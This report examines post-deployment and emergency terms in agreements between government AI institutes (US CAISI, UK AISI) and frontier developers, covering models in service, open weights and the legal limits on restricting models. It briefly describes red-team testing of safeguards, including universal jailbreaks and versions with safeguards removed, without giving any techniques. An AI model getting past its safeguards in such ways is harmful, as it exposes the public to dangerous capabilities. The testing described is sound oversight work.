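# Post-Deployment and Emergency Terms in Government AI Institute Agreements with Developers

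## Government AI institutes, their agreements and models in service

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since set up their own. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, develop these models and provide them to the institutes under voluntary agreements.

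The best-known work under the agreements is pre-deployment testing. Some agreements also provide for post-deployment assessment, in which evaluators examine a model already in service. Customers or the public are using such a model, companies have built products on it, and any dangerous capability the evaluators find may already be available to anyone with an account. It is fairly well settled that evaluators may examine a model in service, but much less clear what has to happen if they find a danger.

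### What the institutes do, and why developers let them

An evaluator gives a model tasks that stand in for a harm, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and records how far the model gets. The evaluator also tests how well the model's safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring customer accounts, or running a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones.

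Testers need a model's safeguards reduced or removed to measure its raw ability. Developers frequently supply such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of three US agreements in May 2026. Testers also measure the safeguards themselves, by leaving them on and looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful tasks, so finding one can give access to most of a model's knowledge about, say, attacking networks.

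The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Doubling every five months is more than a fivefold increase in a year, so a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

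Developers also benefit from these agreements. Governments have knowledge about weapons and attacks, much of it secret, that companies lack. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from several agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. A company also gets an outside assessment of its product. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promoted the service this way in May 2025, saying that people want to know whether someone has checked a model and adding, "we're not going to regulate it." Companies may also hope that a working voluntary arrangement will help them argue against a compulsory one, though this is speculation. OpenAI, at least, values the US centre enough to have asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

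In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the British institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the summit the previous November (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

### Two institutes, several names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came on 29 August 2024. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

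In June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* notes that it stayed inside NIST. However, its new name omitted "safety", and its brief changed. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It was to focus on what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

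By October 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, and the centre put it on official guidance the same month. The Associated Press explained in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so its use here is not a technical claim. The centre is small, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has only an acting director, it has stopped publishing its research, and the White House has begun to direct some of its staff. CAISI is the handier name to use because it appears in the agreements of May 2026.

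Britain's AI Safety Institute opened at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and expressly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the work would not change, while eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original mandate. The dispute matters little for a dangerous model in service, because the institute still covers the risks that could justify urgent action. A change in July 2026 may matter more. The prime minister broke up the institute's parent department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office,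 at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

### What a memorandum is worth

Both governments have used memoranda of understanding (MoUs) with developers. An MoU is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, usually without legal force. If one side stops doing its part, the other can complain or end the arrangement, but ordinarily it cannot enforce the MoU in court.

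A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce, by awarding damages or sometimes by ordering performance. A licence is permission from an authority to do something the law otherwise forbids, and the authority can attach conditions to it or revoke it. A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it.

Suppose government testers find a jailbreak that lets users of a popular model plan attacks on hospitals, and the developer thinks the risk is exaggerated. If the testers have only a memorandum with the developer, they can only try to persuade it to act. If a contract required the developer to fix such faults within two days, the government could sue, but a lawsuit is too slow for a problem that needs fixing within hours. If the developer needed a licence to offer the model, the licensing authority could suspend it. And if a statute gave an official the power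 to halt a dangerous service, the official could do so immediately, and the developer could appeal afterwards.

A document's title is weak evidence of what it obliges the parties to do. MoUs are usually not binding, but courts look at what a document commits the parties to, so a memorandum full of firm promises may turn out to be a contract. Official announcements also use the word "agreement" loosely. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding but described those of May 2026 only as agreements. CAISI's deal with OpenMined, a non-profit, is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which has its own rules under US law. NIST lists it alongside a memorandum with another federal body, the General Services Administration.

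### What a developer can do to a model in service

Most frontier models run on servers that the developer owns or rents. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, without ever holding a copy of the model. Every request passes through the developer's software, which the developer can change at any time without asking users. All the actions below depend on this arrangement and are listed roughly from mildest to most severe.

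The mildest measure is to tighten a classifier, which has the advantage of not requiring the model to be retrained. A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent requests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, wrongly blocking one more request in a thousand means blocking 100,000 more a day, many of them from biologists or security engineers whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

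The developer can also switch off a feature, such as web browsing or code execution, while the model continues to answer questions. This helps when the danger comes from actions the model can take on its own, but does little when it comes from information the model can provide.

A developer can block some users by closing accounts, refusing service to whole countries, or limiting the model to customers it has vetted. How well this works depends on how well the developer knows its customers, and a determined user may come back through a second account or a reseller.

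Slowing the service means capping how many requests an account can make per hour. A cap greatly hinders an attacker who needs thousands of attempts but barely affects someone who needs one good answer.

A developer that suspends a model refuses all requests to it temporarily but keeps it ready to resume. Withdrawing the model ends the service permanently, so customers have to rebuild their products on another model that may behave differently. Either step stops the dangerous use but also every legitimate one, including use by people defending networks against attack. If a cloud company also serves the model from its own data centres, that company has to suspend or withdraw it too.

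The order is only rough. Cutting off an entire country may hurt more people than slowing everyone down a little.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISI wrote with the US National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The definition of an incident covers only actions that nobody instructed. It excludes the most common worry about a model in service, that a user will jailbreak it into helping with a crime, because the user has instructed the model.

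### Why open weights defeat nearly all of this

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models.

Once users have downloaded a model, they can run it without going through the developer. They can leave out the classifier and, with some further training, remove the refusals. The developer has no account to close or slow down, and it cannot turn off features. Shutting down its own service does not affect copies running elsewhere. Taking the file off its website stops new downloads from that address but leaves existing copies in use. The developer can also ask companies that host the model for others to stop, which could affect users who lack their own hardware.

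Institutes can still test open-weight models, since they need no agreement to download a public file. The British government promised in February 2025 that its institute would test models "open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. But even if an institute learns a great deal about such a model, there may be nobody in a position to act on the result.

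Open weights also limit what a government gains by restricting a closed model. In tests of cyber skills, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, suspending a closed model for its hacking ability would still give defenders perhaps half a year to patch flaws before anyone can download a similar model. This estimate covers only cyber skills, and the gap may be different for biology.

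### Requests and orders

A restriction request is a government's request, without legal force, that a developer limit, change or withdraw a model in service. A restriction order is a legally binding instruction to do the same. Either can cover any of the actions above, from a tighter classifier to full withdrawal, and a cooperative developer might respond to both in the same way and just as quickly. If the developer refuses a request, the government can rely only on persuasion, publicity and any goodwill it has, whereas refusing an order breaks the law.

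UK AISI can only make requests. It "is not a regulator", according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The report warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ", and lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. Even a new statute would have limited reach, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. By contrast, the US road safety agency crash-tests vehicles, sets binding standards, and can order a recall of cars already on the road.

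Policymakers and advocates disagree about whether AI should have something similar. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups asked for binding federal standards, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. That month, the administration backed a voluntary safety pact, under which Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

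In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A request carries more weight than its wording suggests when it comes from a government that also buys the company's products or could find a legal power to enforce it. In June 2026 the US government had two released models suspended, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but it did not use a testing agreement to do so.

An agreement could prepare for such moments with an emergency term, a clause that sets out who may ask for urgent action on a model, on what evidence, how fast, and how the action ends. Little groundwork exists for such a clause. More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but the resulting report, summarised in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

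The main agreements and events run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute announces memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute and announces a memorandum with Anthropic |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | US government has Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suspended |
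| 22 July 2026 | Cabinet Office announces that it will take over responsibility for UK AISI |
| September 2026 | Trump asks leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact |
| 12 October 2026 | Reuters relays a report that three CAISSI officials will move to the White House |
| 18 November 2026 | MPs publish their call for a British power to restrict or halt deployment |

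## What the US agreements say about released models

CAISI and its predecessor have announced testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Neither the government nor the companies have published the full text of any agreement, and no known freedom-of-information release, court filing or congressional document contains one. Outsiders know the terms only from two short announcements and some remarks by officials and executives. Press officers write announcements to make a good impression and leave out most of the detail, so a term missing from an announcement may still be in the agreement.

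### Attempts to get the texts

The best-known lawsuit over government AI records does not cover the CAISI agreements. It concerns a Freedom of Information Act request that the non-profit group Protect Democracy sent to four federal bodies in August 2026. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) gave the court a copy of the request, which covers a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models before release and GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as defendants, but not NIST, which presumably holds the agreements.

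On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists the framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a model. No CAISI agreement is on the list. The government's grounds for refusing included national security and confidential commercial information, and NIST could cite both if someone asked it for the agreements.

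Such a request might still succeed. The Intercept (2026) sued under the same act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though many of the pages were heavily redacted. A memorandum with a civilian measurement agency should be less sensitive than a military contract.

NIST released the announcement on 5 May 2026, and the Commerce Department had taken it down by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site, but removing the announcement would not in itself end the agreements. Copies survive, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) independently records most of the same terms.

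### The wording of 2024

According to NIST, each 2024 memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive access to a company's "major new models" "prior to and following their public release". The institute could therefore test a model against a jailbreak published three months after launch.

NIST did not explain who decides whether a model is "major", or how long access lasts. Developers often update a released model without renaming it, and on a narrow reading such an update would not count as a major new model.

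NIST did not describe the form of access either, so it is unclear whether the institute gets more than a customer would after release. Once a model is on sale, the institute can open an account like anyone else. The memorandum adds to that only if it gives testers something customers don't get, such as a version without safeguards, a higher cap on requests, records of how people are misusing the model, or permission to attack it, which a developer's terms of use would normally forbid.

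Access only lets the institute examine a model. NIST wrote that the institute, together with its British counterpart, also "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on "potential safety improvements to their models". This statement describes the institute's own plans and comes after the paragraph on the memoranda, so it may not be a term of the memoranda. A generous reading of "feedback" could include advice to switch off a feature or suspend a model for safety, but on a strict reading the institute may offer advice and the company may ignore it.

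The memoranda also provided for joint research on ways to reduce risks. Such research could produce a better classifier, but agreeing to study a remedy does not commit a developer to apply it to a product already in use.

### The renegotiated memoranda

The 2024 wording is also out of date. In May 2026 NIST wrote that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

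The updated memoranda are not public, and NIST did not say what had changed. This matters most for Anthropic, because the government had two of its models suspended the following month. The fullest official description of Anthropic's agreement covers a version that the parties have since replaced.

The renegotiation could have removed access after release, but this is unlikely because NIST described CAISI's agreements with frontier developers in general as covering released models. It is equally unlikely that CAISI gained much firmer terms, since Lutnick had promised a year earlier not to regulate AI.

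### The wording of 2026

The May 2026 announcement is more detailed, but it also covers pre-release testing first. Under the three new agreements, CAISI will carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". The announcement doesn't mention released models until two paragraphs later, where NIST wrote that CAISI's agreements "enable" evaluation before release "as well as post-deployment assessment and other research".

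The term "post-deployment assessment" lets CAISI examine a model in service, but CAISI does not promise to do so, and no event, such as a new jailbreak, obliges it to look again. The limit to "major new models" is gone, so on a broad reading older models and unannounced updates could qualify. "Assessment" might also cover more than testing, such as a study of how customers use the model. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commentary site, reads the agreements as providing for "post-deployment information-sharing", but NIST mentioned information-sharing in a different sentence and did not link it to deployment. On a narrow reading, the words "and other research" suggest that the assessment is one research activity among several, not a regular check on live products. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations but did not say how many were of released models.

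NIST wrote in its 2026 announcement that the agreements support information-sharing, "driving voluntary product improvements". No other wording in the announcement deals with changing a product because of a test. CAISI may report a flaw, and developers sometimes fix it. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. But "voluntary" leaves the developer to decide whether and when to make a fix. NIST had little reason to include the word except to make this clear, so this strict reading is more convincing than a generous one in which a company that invites testers in has accepted, at least in good faith, that it should take their results seriously. The phrase also fits patches and tighter classifiers much better than a suspension, because withdrawing a product is hardly an improvement to it.

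Developers "frequently provide" models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This describes a practice, which a developer could stop without breaking any public promise. Test results from these models also do not by themselves prove that a released model endangers the public. Suppose CAISI finds that a version without safeguards can plan an attack on a water utility. Customers do not have that version, so the testers would also need a jailbreak that works on the released one. A developer reluctant to act could object that they have not found one. However, officials who have tested the version without safeguards already know how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, which would save time when one appears.

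The agreements "support testing in classified environments". The results may also be classified, in which case a company can act on them only if someone there has the clearance to read them. NIST did not mention cleared contacts at the companies or unclassified summaries for everyone else. Cleared staff might see the full evidence, including details officials could not put in an ordinary email, but a developer might also be asked to restrict a product without being shown why.

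The second worry has some basis in later policy. A June 2026 executive order set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the assessments with developers, as Senator Ted Budd noted in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

**The TRAINS Taskforce.** Evaluators from across government "may participate" in tests and "regularly provide feedback" through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US institute founded the group in November 2024 with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Pentagon's members include its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to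 Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which announced its membership in PNNL (2024). The group's job was to carry out an October 2024 national security directive, according to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*.

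CAISI is too small to employ its own specialists in every kind of weapon, so it borrows them through the TRAINS taskforce. The taskforce also puts CAISI's findings in front of departments with powers or money that CAISI lacks, including the Pentagon, a large customer of several of the same developers. On a generous reading, this could help an alarming result about a released model reach someone who can act on it. But NIST described TRAINS only as a group of experts and gave it no decisions to make, and it is unclear whether the group's feedback goes to the developer or only to CAISI. Developers might also hesitate over how widely their results are shared, since a company that shares a model with a measurement agency is in effect sharing it with defence and intelligence officials too.

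NIST wrote that the agreements have the "flexibility required to rapidly respond" to "continued AI advancements", meaning progress in the technology, not a danger in a particular product. Most likely, CAISI can add a new model or a new kind of test without renegotiating. On a generous reading, the loose drafting also leaves room for urgent requests, but a developer would be just as free to refuse them.

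### What no public wording mentions

Officials dealing with a dangerous deployed model would want at least five terms that neither announcement contains. The closest public wording falls well short of each.

| Term | Nearest public wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | "Information-sharing" (2026) | Which events a developer must report, and to whom |
| Emergency contact | CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, research and best practice (2026) | Whether anyone is on call, at CAISI or at the developer |
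| Deadline | "Regularly provide feedback" (2026) | Any number of hours or days |
| Power to ask for a restriction | "Feedback" on "potential safety improvements" (2024) | Whether feedback can include such a request, and whether the developer must answer |
| Route back to service | None | Who decides that a fix is good enough, and on what test |

The lack of any public mention is weaker evidence against some of these terms than others. Press releases don't usually include emergency phone numbers, so the agreements may well name contacts, and people who test models together probably have each other's numbers anyway. A right to ask for a model's withdrawal would have been news, but both sides had reasons not to publicize one. The administration had promised not to regulate, and a developer does not want customers to worry that the product they build on could disappear.

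Better evidence comes from June 2026, when the government used export controls to get the two models suspended even though it already had an updated memorandum with Anthropic. Either the memorandum had no suitable term, or officials thought the term was too weak or too slow.

Any government official can ask a developer for a restriction without special power. A written term would be useful mainly because it could require the developer to answer by a deadline and both sides to keep a record.

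Some members of Congress have been asking for rules of this kind. On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about access to AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked who decides whether a model may stay in service, what part CAISI plays, what standards apply to emergency action, how a company can challenge the evidence, and what has to happen before the government lifts a restriction. They also asked what legal authority officials have when they request changes to a model "formally or informally", sometimes with the prospect of a penalty if the company refuses, and how the government records such requests. The senators seem to have known of no document that answered these questions, although they may not have seen the CAISI agreements.

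### Whether a bad result obliges anyone to act

No public statement by the officials or executives involved commits anyone to act on a bad result. In 2024 they mostly talked about testing before release. SC Magazine reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, also spoke of testing "before widespread deployment". In FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, he added that the work "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks". In this description, the company decides what to do about any problems the government helps it find.

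Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. She contrasted them with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that carried penalties for violations and was then awaiting the governor's signature. Altman had posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at the bill. If she was right, the federal agreement appealed to OpenAI partly because it carried no penalties.

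Officials were no more specific in 2026. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, spoke of "rigorous measurement science" and of scaling up the centre's work, but did not say what a developer should do after a failed test. The administration did not disclose any controls it might impose in response to results. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes the evaluations as voluntary for all five companies, although its headline suggests they are compulsory.

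### Why CAISI cannot order a withdrawal

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and by June 2026 Congress had not passed a law establishing CAISI. That month the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice its 2026 budget. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost.

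For now, CAISI relies on NIST's general powers to measure things, do research, write voluntary standards and sign agreements with companies. It has no authority to license AI models, fine their developers or order anyone to withdraw a model. The commerce secretary can tell CAISI what to work on but cannot give it a power that Congress has not granted. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but it does so through a different body, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

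NIST has the same limited role in other fields. For instance, it publishes the technical requirements for petrol pumps, but state inspectors shut down pumps that give short measure. Congress can give NIST stronger powers, and since 2002 it has let NIST demand evidence when investigating serious building collapses, though NIST can still only recommend changes to building codes. NIST has no similar power to investigate AI models.

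CAISI could still put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings, since customers may avoid a product that government testers have criticised. It published findings on the open-weight models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But in his June 2026 letter, Budd cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and he asked the White House to let it resume. A developer can more easily ignore a warning it knows the public will never see.

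The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation of every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, however bad the result, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

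## What the UK memoranda and similar deals say

Britain has published the full text of its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so outsiders can check them for missing terms, which they cannot do with the American agreements. None of the three has a procedure for dealing with a dangerous model that is already in use. But they are broad partnership documents, mostly about public services, data centres and economic growth, and each devotes a paragraph or less to UK AISI. The institute gets access to models under separate arrangements, which do not appear to be public.

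### The Bletchley understanding

The British deals grew out of an understanding that governments and companies reached on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The list includes Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon Web Services and the developers that later signed memoranda.

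According to the UK government (2023), the participants recognised that both sides had a part in testing the next generation of models, "both before and after models are deployed", so the idea included released models from the start. They also agreed that governments have a role in seeing that outside testing takes place. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models are safe.

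The government's account covers only testing, sharing results and working towards common standards. It leaves open who decides what to do about a bad result, although someone else presumably has a say if companies no longer decide alone. A chair's statement only summarises a discussion, so it is weaker than even a memorandum. Five months later, some accounts no longer mentioned testing after release. The Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*, for example, described a voluntary scheme for testing new models before their release.

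### The three texts

**Anthropic, February 2025.** Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. Most of it is about using AI to help citizens find government information, and about supply chains, start-ups and scientific research. UK AISI appears in one bullet point, in which Anthropic and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to "work together to mitigate these risks".

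This bullet point would be weak support for a request to suspend a model, though an official could cite it when asking for a better classifier. "Mitigate" could cover anything up to withdrawing a model, and "AI systems" is broad enough to include released ones. But the parties are to work together, so neither can instruct the other, and their stated purpose in reducing the risks is to "enable the significant AI opportunities".

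The only other wording about models in use concerns the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models. The government wants to use this data to understand how AI is spreading through the economy. The index could help officials estimate who would be harmed by a suspension, but the memorandum does not describe it as a way to report attacks.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) has a section on "technical information exchange", after longer ones on adoption and infrastructure. The parties "will collaborate" to understand and mitigate security risks, but the wording is weaker for specific activities. The work "may include" a "new technical information sharing programme" between OpenAI and UK AISI, joint safety research, and developing "safeguards that protect the public".

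An information-sharing programme would be a natural channel for urgent news about a deployed model, such as a jailbreak that criminals have started to trade. But the two sides could honour the memorandum without setting one up. If they have set one up, the memorandum does not give its rules, so outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI must report a jailbreak within a day or can wait for a quarterly meeting.

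The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most detailed of the three on security. Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", a phrase the parties did not define. "Priority" could mean access before other outside testers or before the public. "Technical access" could mean a version without safeguards, or just a generous cap on requests.

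Their access terms were not limited to unreleased models, so a released model qualifies as long as it counts as a frontier model. That condition may exclude older models, which leave the frontier when better ones overtake them. Companies may have built products on these models, and millions of people may still be using them.

The parties also promise to exchange information more fully on AI capabilities "and their real-world impacts", including indicators of "emerging security risks". Most real-world impacts come after release, so this is the best basis in any of the British texts for sharing information about a deployed model. It seems better suited to trends than to emergencies. An indicator might be a rising share of users asking for help with malware, but the memorandum does not oblige Google DeepMind to notify anyone when a single user gets that help.

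A data clause could cause further delay because it bars the parties from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. The best evidence of misuse is often a record of what users typed, which may well include names, addresses and other personal details. Unless the two sides already have a data-sharing agreement, Google DeepMind would have to remove those details before handing over the records, or negotiate an agreement during an emergency.

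This memorandum is the only one of the three with a fixed term. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. None of the three has an exit clause, but since all are voluntary, either side can presumably withdraw at any time.

Each memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", with slightly different wording for Google DeepMind. "Without prejudice" means that the memorandum does not affect any such agreement. The parties may therefore also have contracts about testing. They probably have at least a confidentiality agreement, since a developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without one. None of the three memoranda contains an emergency term, but a binding agreement could still contain one.

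Each memorandum also separates the partnership from government purchasing. Google DeepMind's participation is to "neither advantage nor disadvantage" it in competing for contracts. This protects rival bidders, but it also makes it harder for officials to hint that a company will lose business if it refuses a safety request. The government also has reason to hesitate before making such a request, because suspending a model could take down a public service that depends on it. Anthropic, for example, is developing an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, as AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

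### The separate arrangements for access

UK AISI was already testing models when the government signed the memoranda. DSIT and Anthropic agreed to "continue" their collaboration, and OpenAI had an "existing partnership" with the institute. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a research memorandum separate from the company's memorandum with DSIT. It covers shared data, joint publications, and research on AI's economic effects and on monitoring chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. The institute described this as building on "our existing work together on frontier model testing", so the testing itself falls under some earlier arrangement.

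The institute also has a partnership with Microsoft, which has no published memorandum with the British government. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* lists "real-world mitigation impact" among the aims of the company's work with both the British and American institutes. Neither announcement comes with the text of an agreement.

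In his March answer, Narayan directed MPs to GOV.UK for the "full details" of the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three memoranda are there in full, but they do not cover which models UK AISI receives, in what form or when. Two months earlier, an MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given to its Gemini 3 model. In another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Since the government will not confirm which models it has tested, it is unlikely to publish the terms on which it tests them.

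The minister Narayan wrote that UK AISI evaluates models "both pre and post deployment" in voluntary collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ministers are vaguer about what happens after the tests. In an April 2026 answer, the government wrote that the institute works with companies to "suggest mitigations" and that its findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). Suggesting a mitigation for a released model would be the mildest form of restriction request, but the government claimed results only for unreleased models.

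In July 2026, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to the closed frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that UK AISI had evaluated all their core recent models (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He attributed this to the institute's skill, since no law requires the companies to cooperate, and called the access "very tenuous". The committee's chair had already pointed out that the United States had recently delayed British access to some models.

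UK AISI has reason to be careful about what it asks for, because its access is tenuous. A developer that has just lost revenue because the institute wanted a model suspended could take longer to provide the next one. The institute would know less about the new model, and that model might be more dangerous. But an institute that never asks for anything unwelcome is of limited use in an emergency. The published memoranda do nothing to ease this problem. A term protecting the institute's access after a dispute would help, even if it were not legally binding, because a developer that cut off access would be visibly breaking its word.

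At the same hearing, Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, told Narayan that Britain could not stop models from being released. Narayan agreed, saying, "We cannot stop those models". He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, and argued that the country should prepare to withstand attacks instead of hoping to contain the technology. This is a fair argument against relying on restrictions alone, but it is less persuasive against a temporary restriction, which might give defenders time to prepare.

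British regulators have some powers over AI systems already in use. In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system from being deployed. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he could name only the conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law. Most other regulators check compliance after release, but their powers are tied to particular harms, such as breaches of privacy or illegal content online. None of the regimes he described deals with a model's skill at hacking, which is the sort of danger UK AISI tests for.

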